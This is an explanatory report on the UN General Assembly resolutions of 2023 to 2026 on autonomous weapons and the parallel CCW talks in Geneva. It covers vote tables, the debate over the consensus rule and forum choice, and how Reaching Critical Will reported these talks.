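# Katrin Geyer, Reaching Critical Will and the UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons

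## Katrin Geyer, Reaching Critical Will and the two UN forums

Katrin Geyer works on the environment for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915. Reaching Critical Will (RCW) is WILPF's disarmament programme. Its staff and outside contributors report on UN disarmament meetings, including those on autonomous weapons, and the programme campaigns for a treaty to ban such weapons. Since 2023, states have discussed these weapons in two UN forums. The General Assembly in New York passes resolutions by majority vote. A smaller group of states meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one of them can block a decision. Much of the debate about a treaty is over which forum should negotiate it.

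An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Sensor readings and software determine what it hits and when. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, writing in Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), emphasizes that the weapon processes sensor data in place of human input. The ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) emphasizes that, as a result, the user probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or where, or when. A remotely piloted drone is not an AWS as long as its operator picks each target. An AWS need not use artificial intelligence, though the ICRC warns that AI makes the results much harder to predict.

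UN documents usually say "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but the word "lethal" is contested. Laura Varella, Reaching Critical Will's coordinator, wrote in the same issue of its report that some states insist on keeping the word, and that it could exempt weapons that injure people or damage objects.

### Geyer's posts and signed work

Before COP28, the UN climate conference in late 2023, WILPF named Geyer as its "Environment Advisor" and its contact for its demilitarisation work there. By October 2025, a WILPF staff list gave her title as "Environmental Focal Point", and WILPF's *People* page still gave that title in November 2026. The lists don't include start dates.

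Her recent signed writing fits the title. She wrote two blog posts with Mitzi Jonelle Tan, who grew up in the Philippines and describes what typhoons do there. In the post of 28 April 2026, Tan and Geyer (2026) give eight reasons why the world should not put military spending ahead of a liveable planet. In the other, *9 Ways Fossil Fuels Are Tied to Conflict*, they argue for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop oil, gas and coal from feeding wars.

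The RCW editions checked contain no piece signed by Geyer on the 2023 autonomous weapons resolution, the Secretary-General's 2024 report or the 2025 consultations. Catherine Connolly of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wrote the chapter of 14 October 2023 on the first draft resolution. Varella wrote the editorial of 7 May 2025, before the New York consultations, and Ray Acheson, RCW's director, wrote the one of 15 May, after them. Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page listed three people in January 2026 (Acheson, the manager Emma Bjertén, and Varella), and Geyer was not among them. Two authors at the Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote the October 2023 edition's chapter on the environment, which is now Geyer's subject. Geyer's employer wants a ban, but a staff list doesn't show which forum she thinks should write one.

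### What Reaching Critical Will publishes

RCW began in 1999 as a project to monitor disarmament talks, and Acheson has led it since 2007, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where Acheson is a visiting researcher. RCW's coverage of the General Assembly's disarmament committee goes back to 2002, according to its *UN General Assembly First Committee* page.

Three of Reaching Critical Will's periodicals cover autonomous weapons. The *First Committee Monitor* comes out weekly while that committee sits in New York each autumn. The *CCW Report* follows the Geneva meetings. The *AWS Diplomacy Report* covered the consultations of May 2025, which were part of neither the First Committee nor the Geneva meetings. The website often shows only the *Monitor*'s editorial, written by Acheson, and the other contributors' articles are in the PDF of the complete edition.

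The 14 October 2023 edition of Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023) lists eighteen entries, from nuclear weapons to youth and education, and its chapters carry their authors' names and organisations. The opening pages of Acheson's editorial are about the war in Gaza. People at RCW wrote about chemical weapons, the arms trade and gender. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London wrote about biological weapons, Paul Meyer of ICT4Peace about cyber security, and Jessica West of Project Ploughshares about outer space. RCW also used outside contributors the next year, when the opening issue included a piece by the Princeton researcher Mian (2024), *Nuclear War Effects and Scientific Research*, on the case for a new UN study of nuclear war. In Reaching Critical Will's *E-News, November 2025* (2025), the staff describe their own role as coordinating and publishing the *Monitor*,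 with experts supplying the insights, so it is imprecise to cite any of it as "RCW says".

The contributors are rarely neutral, and on autonomous weapons they do not claim to be. The same people take notes on UN meetings and try to change the outcome. WILPF was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Reaching Critical Will's undated page *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* lists the programme as a member of the campaign's steering committee and gives its tasks at UN meetings as producing a daily report, making statements to the delegates and working with other campaigners.

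Connolly's 2023 chapter mixes the two jobs. Most of it records who said what. Kiribati wanted a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on systems that target humans, and Equatorial Guinea wanted binding rules to keep enough human control over force. Connolly gives one sentence to the states that supported continuing the Geneva talks, naming Belgium, Brazil, Israel and France. Belgium also co-sponsored the new resolution, so a state could support the Geneva talks without opposing action in New York. Connolly then reports the statement of Stop Killer Robots, her own organisation, and ends with its appeal to governments to start negotiating a treaty.

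The chapter is still a usable record, and readers can check its quotations against RCW's archive of delegations' statements. It is harder to check whether the chapter gives each speech due weight. The other main English-language chronicler of these talks is Human Rights Watch, but Human Rights Watch (2024) describes itself as a cofounder of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations in 70 countries. RCW belongs to the same campaign, so when the two agree on what a meeting achieved, their accounts are not fully independent.

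The operation is also small and has been shrinking. In Reaching Critical Will's *December 2025 E-News* (2025), Acheson wrote that the programme was struggling and that Bjertén would lose her job by March 2026 because of budget cuts at WILPF. RCW's staff page listed three people in January 2026, and only one of them, Varella, was still on WILPF's list in November 2026.

### From the First Committee to the General Assembly

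The First Committee, one of the General Assembly's six main committees, handles disarmament and international security. All 193 UN members have a seat on it. Its sessions last about five weeks; the 2026 session ran from 5 October to 6 November, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *General Assembly First Committee eighty-first session*. Delegations give general speeches, then debate topic by topic, then vote.

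A resolution starts as a draft that one or more states put forward, and the UN gives it an "L." number. Austria tabled the first draft on autonomous weapons, L.56, in October 2023. The library record of the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* draft lists 27 sponsors, including Germany, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. During the session, sponsors negotiate the wording with other delegations and can submit a revised text, and a minority of states has its main influence through these negotiations. Acheson (2024), in *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, complained that most of the nuclear-armed states had considerably diluted the 2024 draft that set up the New York consultations, though they could not stop it.

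The committee votes first and recommends the drafts it approves to the full Assembly, which votes on them in December. Because the same states vote both times, the second result is rarely surprising. The United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) lists both results. A draft on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East passed in committee on 27 October 2023 by 176 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and in the Assembly by 179 to 1, again with 3 abstentions.

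Delegations can also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, which lets them object to one passage without rejecting the whole text, or support a passage without backing the whole text. On another Middle East draft that day, about the risk of nuclear proliferation, two paragraphs of the preamble won 164 and 165 votes, but only 148 states backed the complete text and 28 abstained. The final vote alone may not show how much states disagree about a text's contents.

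The committee decides by a simple majority of members present and voting. The UN Charter sets the same rule for the Assembly on most matters, but requires a two-thirds majority on "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security. Abstentions do not count as votes in either case. The autonomous weapons resolutions have easily met both thresholds.

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly makes recommendations to its members on disarmament, so a government that votes for a resolution and then ignores it breaks no treaty. Passing the same resolution again does not make it binding. Several come back every year with little or no change in the text, according to the *United Nations First Committee* page of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security organisation.

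The Assembly can, however, direct the UN's own work. It can ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, or schedule meetings for diplomats, and it used both powers on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. It can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would be a legally binding instrument, but only for the states that chose to join.

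### The CCW and its Group of Governmental Experts

The CCW is a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself contains general provisions, and the rules on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, are in separate protocols that states accept one by one. New CCW law on autonomous weapons would most naturally be another protocol.

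Stop Killer Robots counts 128 parties, which leaves out about a third of the UN's members. Connolly's 2023 chapter names four of these non-parties that spoke about autonomous weapons in the First Committee that autumn, some for the first time: Haiti, Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati and Vanuatu.

In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned the Human Rights Council in Geneva about autonomous weapons. The CCW parties decided that year to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014, and in 2016 they set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025), a history by the Stockholm peace research institute, traces the talks from there to an "inflection point" in 2026.

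The GGE consists of government delegations, not independent specialists, despite its name. SIPRI describes it as open-ended, meaning that every CCW party may take part and that other states and international organisations may attend as observers. Campaign groups and academics also attend as observers. Observers can speak if the parties let them but have no say in decisions, and Varella reports that some states have objected to their taking part at all.

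The parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if none of them objects. This is weaker than unanimous approval, because a state that dislikes a decision can stay silent, or can record its disagreement and let the decision stand. Russia recorded its disagreement in the First Committee in November 2024, when it dissociated itself from the consensus on the following year's programme of work. Varella complains that some governments use the consensus rule as a veto.

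The consensus rule applies at every stage. The parties need consensus to give the GGE a mandate, and the GGE needs consensus to adopt its report. The parties then need consensus to start negotiations based on the report, and again to adopt the resulting text. One government can halt the process at any of these points, even if it agreed at an earlier one.

The parties agreed the latest mandate on 17 November 2023, while L.56 was between its committee vote and its Assembly vote. They told the GGE to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Elements are possible parts of a later text, such as a description of the weapons and lists of what to prohibit and what to restrict. The group was to do this "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration with no legal force. Human Rights Watch pointed out within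 weeks that the parties had not instructed the group to negotiate. Even if the group fully succeeded, it would only produce an agreed list of elements, and the parties would need a new consensus to start negotiations.

The timetable allowed up to 20 days of meetings across 2024 and 2025. The group was to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case to report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The chair worked through a rolling text, a draft of the elements that he revised as delegations commented. Varella (2025), in *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm*, counted the session of 3–7 March 2025 as the third under the mandate and already saw the deadline approaching. The group did not finish in 2025, and delegations were still discussing the rolling text at the session of 2–6 March 2026, which Varella (2026) reported on in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing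 Line*. The last session ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with a final report. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged the report heavily watered down but thought it still left room for the parties to go further in November.

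## What the General Assembly decided, and how it was reported

The General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each time by a large majority, and 163 states supported another in 2026. The Assembly did not use any of the first three to open treaty negotiations. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | Members not voting in the Assembly |
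|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164-5-8 (1 November) | 152-4-11 (22 December) | 26 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161-3-13 (5 November) | 166-3-15 (2 December) | 9 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156-5-8 (6 November) | 164-6-7 (1 December) | 16 |

These totals changed mostly because attendance changed. The United Nations roll-call for 22 December 2023 lists 26 states as not voting, including Sierra Leone, which had co-sponsored the draft. A year later 17 more states took part, and the yes vote rose by 14. Among states that voted or abstained, support was roughly flat over the three years, with between 90 and 93 per cent voting yes on all six occasions.

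### Resolution 78/241 and the votes on its paragraphs

The United Nations text of the 2023 resolution has a nine-paragraph preamble followed by four numbered paragraphs of decisions. The Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the GGE. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a substantive report, and to invite views from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. It also put the subject on its agenda for the following autumn.

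The preamble affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons and lists the dangers, including an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. It also acknowledges that new technologies could sometimes help to protect civilians. The Assembly did not define an autonomous weapon, propose a moratorium or mention a treaty. The Italian Peace and Disarmament Network, a member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called the vote a major step but acknowledged, in a statement carried by Atlas of Wars, that the text did not call for negotiations.

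Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the draft in committee, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Niger then abstained in the Assembly. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained in both votes.

Delegations also voted separately on 11 of the 13 paragraphs. Nobody asked for a vote on the other two, which praise the promise of new technology and the work of the GGE. The Russian delegate, Belousov, announced before the committee vote that Russia would oppose four paragraphs as well as the whole text. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023) gives the committee's results on them:

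- a preamble paragraph noting a Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies (148-5-8);
- a preamble paragraph acknowledging conferences that the Netherlands, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago had hosted (147-4-11);
- the invitation to the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry to submit views (152-3-9);
- the decision to put the subject on the next session's agenda (154-3-9).

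Belousov did not give a separate reason for each item on the list. In his speech, he complained of an undue focus on human rights and ethics and accused the sponsors of trying to move the discussion from the CCW to the UN. Those complaints account for at least the first and last items. Russia only abstained on the request for the report itself. Judging by its votes, it objected less to a one-off report than to outsiders contributing to it or the Assembly returning to the subject a year later.

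Iran abstained on the text as a whole but shared two of Russia's objections. Its delegate said that human rights belonged in other forums, and that one of the conferences had intentionally excluded some states. Iran also complained that the draft did not define the weapons it addressed.

Single paragraphs receive fewer yes votes than the whole text mainly because fewer delegations take part in those votes. In committee, 177 states voted or abstained on the full draft, but only 161 did so on its opening paragraph. Votes on a paragraph are therefore better compared with votes on other paragraphs than with the total. Among the paragraphs, the request for a report drew the most abstentions, 16, though no state opposed it.

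### Checking Reaching Critical Will against the UN record

Connolly's signed chapter on the 2023 draft was published more than two weeks before the committee voted, so RCW's account of the result is its vote table. That table is unsigned, as are the tables for 2024 and 2025.

The UN General Assembly's verbatim record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), supports the table. RCW lists Russia, Iran and the United States as the first three delegations to explain their votes on L.56, and they spoke in that order. Colombia had missed its turn the day before, and the chair let its delegate make a general statement on small arms and landmines in the middle of the explanations of vote. RCW correctly filed the speech under general statements. RCW's figure for the Assembly vote, 152-4-11, matches the UN roll-call.

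The table contains only names and numbers, so it shows that the United States explained its vote but not what the explanation was. In the speech, the US delegate, Storsve, supported the draft but rejected any "parallel process" outside the GGE. Storsve also said the time was not right to start negotiating a binding instrument. Both points matter for interpreting the 164 yes votes.

### The Secretary-General's report and his 2026 deadline

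In its 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a report reflecting the full range of governments' views, with an annex containing their submissions and those of campaigners, companies and other outsiders. The report appeared in 2024 as document A/79/88.

In its 2024 resolution, the Assembly welcomed the "high number of submissions" and noted one point of agreement, a "broadly shared view" that the international community needed to act "with utmost urgency", in particular through the GGE. This agreement did not extend to a remedy. In the First Committee the year before, Kiribati had asked for bans, the United States had called treaty talks premature, and Russia had rejected both a treaty and a moratorium.

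In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the ICRC called on states to establish new international rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. Guterres favoured a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The Assembly never endorsed the Secretary-General's deadline. In 2024 it noted his "repeated calls" to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument, but did not mention the deadline. The 2025 resolution is weaker still, referring to his calls to "commence" negotiations and adding his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction".

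The deadline will pass without a treaty. In a video message to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Guterres was still urging delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November. Its chair, Julien Thöni, said the parties had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, The Brussels Times reports in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The parties left open whether it would be binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

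### Resolution 79/62 and the New York consultations

In its 2024 resolution, the Assembly scheduled two days of "open informal consultations" in New York for 2025. All member and observer states could take part fully, along with international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) described these as the first talks on the subject that would include all states. In the *First Committee Monitor* editorial of 9 November 2024, Acheson hoped the consultations would bring in more delegations, allow a fuller assessment of the risks and build momentum for a prohibition.

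Much of the resolution links the meeting to the GGE in Geneva. Participants were to consider the Secretary-General's report "in full complementarity with" the GGE and in a way that supported the group's mandate. The Assembly invited the GGE's chair to brief them and asked for the meeting to follow a GGE session if possible. Seven of the twelve operative paragraphs (the numbered ones that contain decisions) mention the GGE, compared with one of four in the previous year's resolution. The Assembly did not ask participants for a report or recommendations, or provide for a second meeting.

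Acheson singled out France, the United Kingdom and the United States for watering down a text meant to get the subject out of a stagnant debate in the CCW. The editorial doesn't say what the sponsors originally wanted or what wording they gave up. RCW's table lists no revised version of L.77, so comparing the UN's numbered drafts doesn't reveal the changes either. The hard bargaining probably took place before Austria submitted L.77.

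The clauses that make the New York meeting an aid to the GGE are the most likely concessions, since a sponsor that wanted a new forum had little reason to propose them. This is only an inference, and some sponsors also support the Geneva talks and may have wanted the clauses themselves.

Even in this form, the meeting was the least popular part of the text. Russia and Israel asked for the recorded votes, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) gives results for 19 paragraphs. In committee, thirteen received between 142 and 148 votes in favour, and the other six received between 131 and 135. Five of those six set up the consultations, and the sixth noted Guterres's calls for a treaty. The lowest vote, 131-4-20, was on the paragraph that set where the meeting would be held, how long it would last and who could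 attend.

The overall total also hides some defections. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), names the states that opposed the resolution or abstained in December 2024, and a comparison with the 2023 roll-call shows who moved:

- India went from voting against to abstaining.
- North Korea went from abstaining to voting against, alongside Belarus and Russia.
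- Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine went from voting in favour to abstaining.

Apart from Nicaragua, the states in the last group are Ukraine and five eastern NATO members. Fear of Russia may well explain why they became warier of limits on a new kind of weapon, though the roll-call doesn't include reasons. Human Rights Watch notes that many of the states that opposed the text or abstained have been investing heavily in military AI.

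The yes vote still reached a record 166, so campaigners could report growing support even though seven governments withdrew theirs that year. The EA Forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the increase from 161 in committee to additional yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

### The 2025 and 2026 resolutions

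Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, and that autumn Austria and 30 co-sponsors tabled a third draft resolution. Isabelle Jones described it for the Stop Killer Robots campaign in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In the key passage, the Assembly asks the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly had not mentioned negotiation in the operative part of either earlier resolution.

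It was a small advance. The phrase sets no date and doesn't specify whether the result should be binding. The request is addressed to the CCW's parties, any one of which can block the start of talks. The Assembly also declined to schedule more consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying where or how. Jones called it "extremely disappointing" that the text again did not reflect what she described as a clear majority wish to launch treaty negotiations urgently.

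Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists Iran, Russia and the United States as the states that asked for recorded votes. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution. In the Assembly, votes against rose from three in 2024 to six in 2025, while abstentions fell from 15 to seven.

The United Nations library record confirms RCW's figure of 164-6-7. It also lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, but Russia is unlikely to have sponsored the text, since it had just asked for votes on it. The sponsorship note is probably a cataloguing error, because it cites the record of a different meeting from the one at which the Assembly adopted the resolution.

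Support held up in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, whose headline figure is within three votes of the record. The First Committee finished its session ten days before the CCW's Review Conference began.

### What a large majority shows

Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban at the Review Conference, according to The Brussels Times. That is about 60 fewer than supported the 2026 resolution. The CCW's smaller membership explains part of the gap, but the GGE's debates also suggest that far fewer governments are ready to negotiate than are willing to vote yes in New York. In September 2025, two months before 156 states voted for L.41 in committee, 42 states told the GGE that they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the rolling text. Some others may have wanted a treaty but disliked that text,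 so 42 is a low estimate of how many states wanted one.

A government could vote for the 2023 resolution and still oppose a treaty. Storsve told the committee that the best way forward was a set of draft articles that the United States had submitted to the GGE with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Those articles focus on clarifying how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. All seven countries voted for resolution 78/241. They risked little by doing so, because the Assembly was only asking for a report. When it asked for a meeting the next year, support fell specifically on the paragraphs requesting it.

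The majorities show that most governments accept the General Assembly as a place to discuss autonomous weapons, though Russia does not. They also show that objectors can't stop the Assembly from acting. Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, but the consultations still went ahead.

The size of a majority is a poor guide to whether a treaty will follow, as two nuclear disarmament votes in RCW's tables show. In 2024 the Assembly voted 176-2-8 for a decision on a proposed treaty to stop the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. Diplomats have pursued that treaty since the 1990s in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, without producing one. The resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons won only 127 votes that year, with 44 against. That treaty has been in force since 2021 because its supporters negotiated it through the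 General Assembly without the nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined it.

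## The case for negotiating outside the CCW, and the 2025 New York consultations

In 2023 Reaching Critical Will published two calls for governments to take autonomous weapons out of the CCW, an editorial by Ray Acheson in May and a report by Laura Varella and Acheson in November. Geyer signed neither. Across these and later texts, Acheson, Varella and their allies argue that a few heavily armed states use the consensus rule as a veto. They also object that a third of the world's governments have no vote in Geneva and that campaigners can be excluded from meetings. In their view, the talks keep to the law of armed conflict and so neglect human rights, including how police and border guards might use the same weapons. Most states want a treaty, they argue, and nothing obliges them to negotiate it in a forum where one government can stop them.

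These are the signatories' views. In its own statement to the New York consultations, WILPF (2025) asked for a treaty, with a moratorium on development in the meantime, but did not say where states should negotiate the treaty.

### Consensus as a veto

Just after the GGE's May 2023 session, Acheson (2023) called it reckless, in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, to stay in the CCW for endless discussion. By Acheson's account, the session's report did little more than tell states to obey the law of armed conflict. It suggested limiting the types of target a system can engage, but it made nothing mandatory and did not mention a ban on systems that target people.

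Acheson also predicted that most of the CCW's parties would ask that autumn for at least twenty days of talks and a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Acheson thought they would probably get ten days, because Russia would not allow more, and a mandate much like the existing one. In November the parties agreed on ten days a year, and the new mandate still did not authorise negotiations. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, dismissed the mandate as "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia was still blocking formal negotiations three years later.

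Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) is the best record of how the blocking works. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The dispute took up two of the session's five days, and states held informal talks behind closed doors for the other three. That July, most states wanted the group to meet for 20 days in 2023. Russia and a few others objected, and the session ended without a decision.

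Consensus formally gives every party the same veto, but Human Rights Watch argues that only powerful states can use it freely, because a small state that blocks a decision risks alienating allies it depends on. If so, consensus protects powerful states, even though they need protection least.

The list of blockers is less clear. Varella, in the May 2025 issue of Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report*, named Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), published two weeks later, named all of these except Australia and South Korea. The six do not act as a bloc. Russia has fought over procedure and opposes any new rules, while the United States has proposed non-binding principles as an alternative to a treaty.

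Acheson also argues that Russia and the United States are buying time for their arms and technology companies to develop the weapons "past the point of no return". The editorial offers no direct evidence of this, but the case for negotiating outside the CCW does not depend on it, because a government that sincerely thinks existing law is enough can stop a negotiation just as easily as a cynical one.

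### The closed meeting of November 2023

The parties met in Geneva from 15 to 17 November 2023. On the first day, while they were confirming the rules of procedure, Russia said that observers, who included UN agencies, the ICRC and campaign groups, should speak only in informal sessions. At least 22 delegations defended the usual practice, among them Australia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia accepted none of the compromises proposed by the chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, and after a full day of argument the parties held the whole meeting informally.

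On the last day, observers had to leave while the parties discussed the draft report and the GGE's new mandate, the most important decision of the week. Varella and Acheson could therefore report who said what about landmines and incendiary weapons, but not which states resisted a stronger mandate. There are no campaigners' notes from these talks to check governments' accounts against.

The complaint about exclusion is partly a complaint about consensus, because most of the states that spoke about observers wanted them to stay, and a majority vote on the rules would probably have kept them in. The exclusion has also been intermittent. At a GGE session in July 2022, Russia and India interrupted a campaign group that was commenting on the draft report, and the chair let the group continue. In June 2024 the GGE's next chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, consulted observers separately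 from the parties. Varella (2024) records in *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* that the ICRC and two campaign groups objected, and that in den Bosch still planned to include observers in the formal session that August.

States outside the CCW have a weaker grievance. They can attend as observers, and they can also join the convention, as Singapore told the November 2023 meeting it had just done. Joining would give them a vote, but because the CCW decides by consensus, that vote is mostly a power to block, which is of little use to a state that wants a treaty.

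### War, policing and borders

Human rights law sets a much stricter standard for police than the one for soldiers in wartime, who may generally attack enemy combatants without first trying to arrest them. Bonnie Docherty writes in the same issue of Reaching Critical Will's report that police force must be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, with lethal force a last resort to protect life. Docherty doubts that a machine could meet this standard, because it could not read a complex situation or talk someone down. Docherty also sees threats to peaceful assembly, since armed machines could frighten people away from protests, and to privacy, since developing the weapons would probably require mass surveillance.

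A CCW protocol would probably not cover police use of autonomous weapons outside war. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) explain in the SIPRI study *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the convention applies in armed conflict and that choosing it as the forum narrows the talks to a subset of humanitarian law. Most states also think questions of international security, such as an arms race, fall outside the GGE's remit. Varella also lists the weapons' environmental effects, international criminal law and a ban on systems that target people as neglected subjects.

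Docherty acknowledges that many CCW parties have called human rights law relevant, though few have explored it in depth. But according to Human Rights Watch, the GGE's final text of September 2026 refers only to humanitarian law, while earlier drafts covered all international law. The final text also omits an earlier reference to ethics. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

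This is the best-supported of RCW's complaints, but it does not by itself require states to leave the CCW. They could write rules for war in Geneva and deal with policing elsewhere. Some diplomats Blanchard and Goussac interviewed suggested the UN Human Rights Council for subjects that the CCW can't address properly. But two bodies would then have to regulate the same weapon, and a manufacturer could sell it to armies and police forces under different rules.

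### Two routes out of Geneva

In May 2023 Acheson did not name an alternative forum, but in November Varella and Acheson named the General Assembly as one possibility. Human Rights Watch had already described two routes. In an independent process, a group of willing governments invites others to a series of conferences and writes the treaty outside the UN. In the other, the General Assembly convenes a UN conference by resolution. Both routes have produced treaties after a consensus forum stalled. The party numbers in the table are from 2022, when the CCW had 126 parties.

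| Treaty | Where talks had stalled | Route | From launch to adoption | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | CCW | Independent, led by Canada | October 1996 to September 1997 | 164 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | CCW | Independent, led by Norway | February 2007 to May 2008 | 110 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | General Assembly conference | Late 2016 to July 2017 | 68 |

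The landmine process began in October 1996, when Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, challenged the governments meeting in Ottawa to return at the end of 1997 and sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Only states that had signed a declaration committing them to conclude a ban in 1997 could take full part in the final talks, though others could observe. Disputes over the text could be settled by a two-thirds vote, but the delegates never needed one. Norway's process on cluster munitions worked in much the same way.

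The entry condition probably matters as much as the voting rule. It keeps out governments that would join the talks only to weaken the text, but for the same reason, a treaty made this way may not bind the countries its drafters worry about most. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both treaties.

A General Assembly conference is open to every UN member, so the resolution has to set the common purpose. In 2016, 123 states voted to convene the conference on nuclear weapons. The Netherlands challenged the final text, and the conference adopted it with one vote against and one abstention. Under the consensus rule, that single objection would have been enough to block the treaty. However, the conference excluded campaign groups and the ICRC from the meetings that finalised the wording, which Human Rights Watch calls "a serious omission". Moving to New York would therefore not necessarily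 end Varella and Acheson's complaint about access in Geneva.

Acheson uses this history to answer the objection that negotiations must include weapon developers. Most disarmament, the editorial says, came from governments concerned about human suffering, working with civil society and the ICRC, and the resulting law then affected the weapons more widely. The landmine treaty has led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines. But the precedents are less clear-cut than Acheson suggests. More than half of the states with cluster munition stockpiles took part in Norway's process, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. Blanchard and Goussac note that Britain's decision to support the draft helped bring in other states with stockpiles. The cluster munitions treaty therefore shows only that negotiators can manage without the largest military powers, since most of the weapon's owners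 took part.

Some governments have also turned against the older bans. These treaties bind only the states that join them, and they are under most strain when a member feels threatened by a neighbour that has not joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland cited security when they announced that they would leave the landmine treaty, as did Ukraine when it moved to suspend its participation. All of them except Finland had stopped voting for the autonomous weapons resolution in December 2024.

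Most diplomats interviewed for the SIPRI study thought a process outside the UN was unlikely or undesirable until states had tried every option inside it. A few wanted to copy the nuclear ban, but others were apprehensive because they thought its supporters had drafted it too quickly and had ignored the interests of some states without nuclear weapons as well as those with them. A General Assembly mandate therefore looks more plausible than a process outside the UN, provided its sponsors take longer than the nuclear ban's supporters did.

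### The New York consultations

On 12 and 13 May 2025, governments discussed autonomous weapons in the forum that Varella and Acheson had recommended. After the opening speeches, the GGE's chair briefed the meeting and a UN official presented the Secretary-General's report. Governments then held sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and one on regional conferences.

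The meeting had no power to negotiate. According to UNODA's page for the event, its mandate was only to further "understanding of the issues involved". But diplomats hoped it would put pressure on the military powers resisting regulation, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*.

Human Rights Watch counted at least two dozen countries that had not joined the CCW among the 96 that attended the New York consultations, which supports the claim that a wider forum brings in governments that the Geneva talks miss. It also means that no more than about 72 of the CCW's 128 parties came. Kiribati, which was outside the convention in 2023, spoke in three sessions. It would have had no vote as an observer in Geneva, but nothing was put to a vote in New York.

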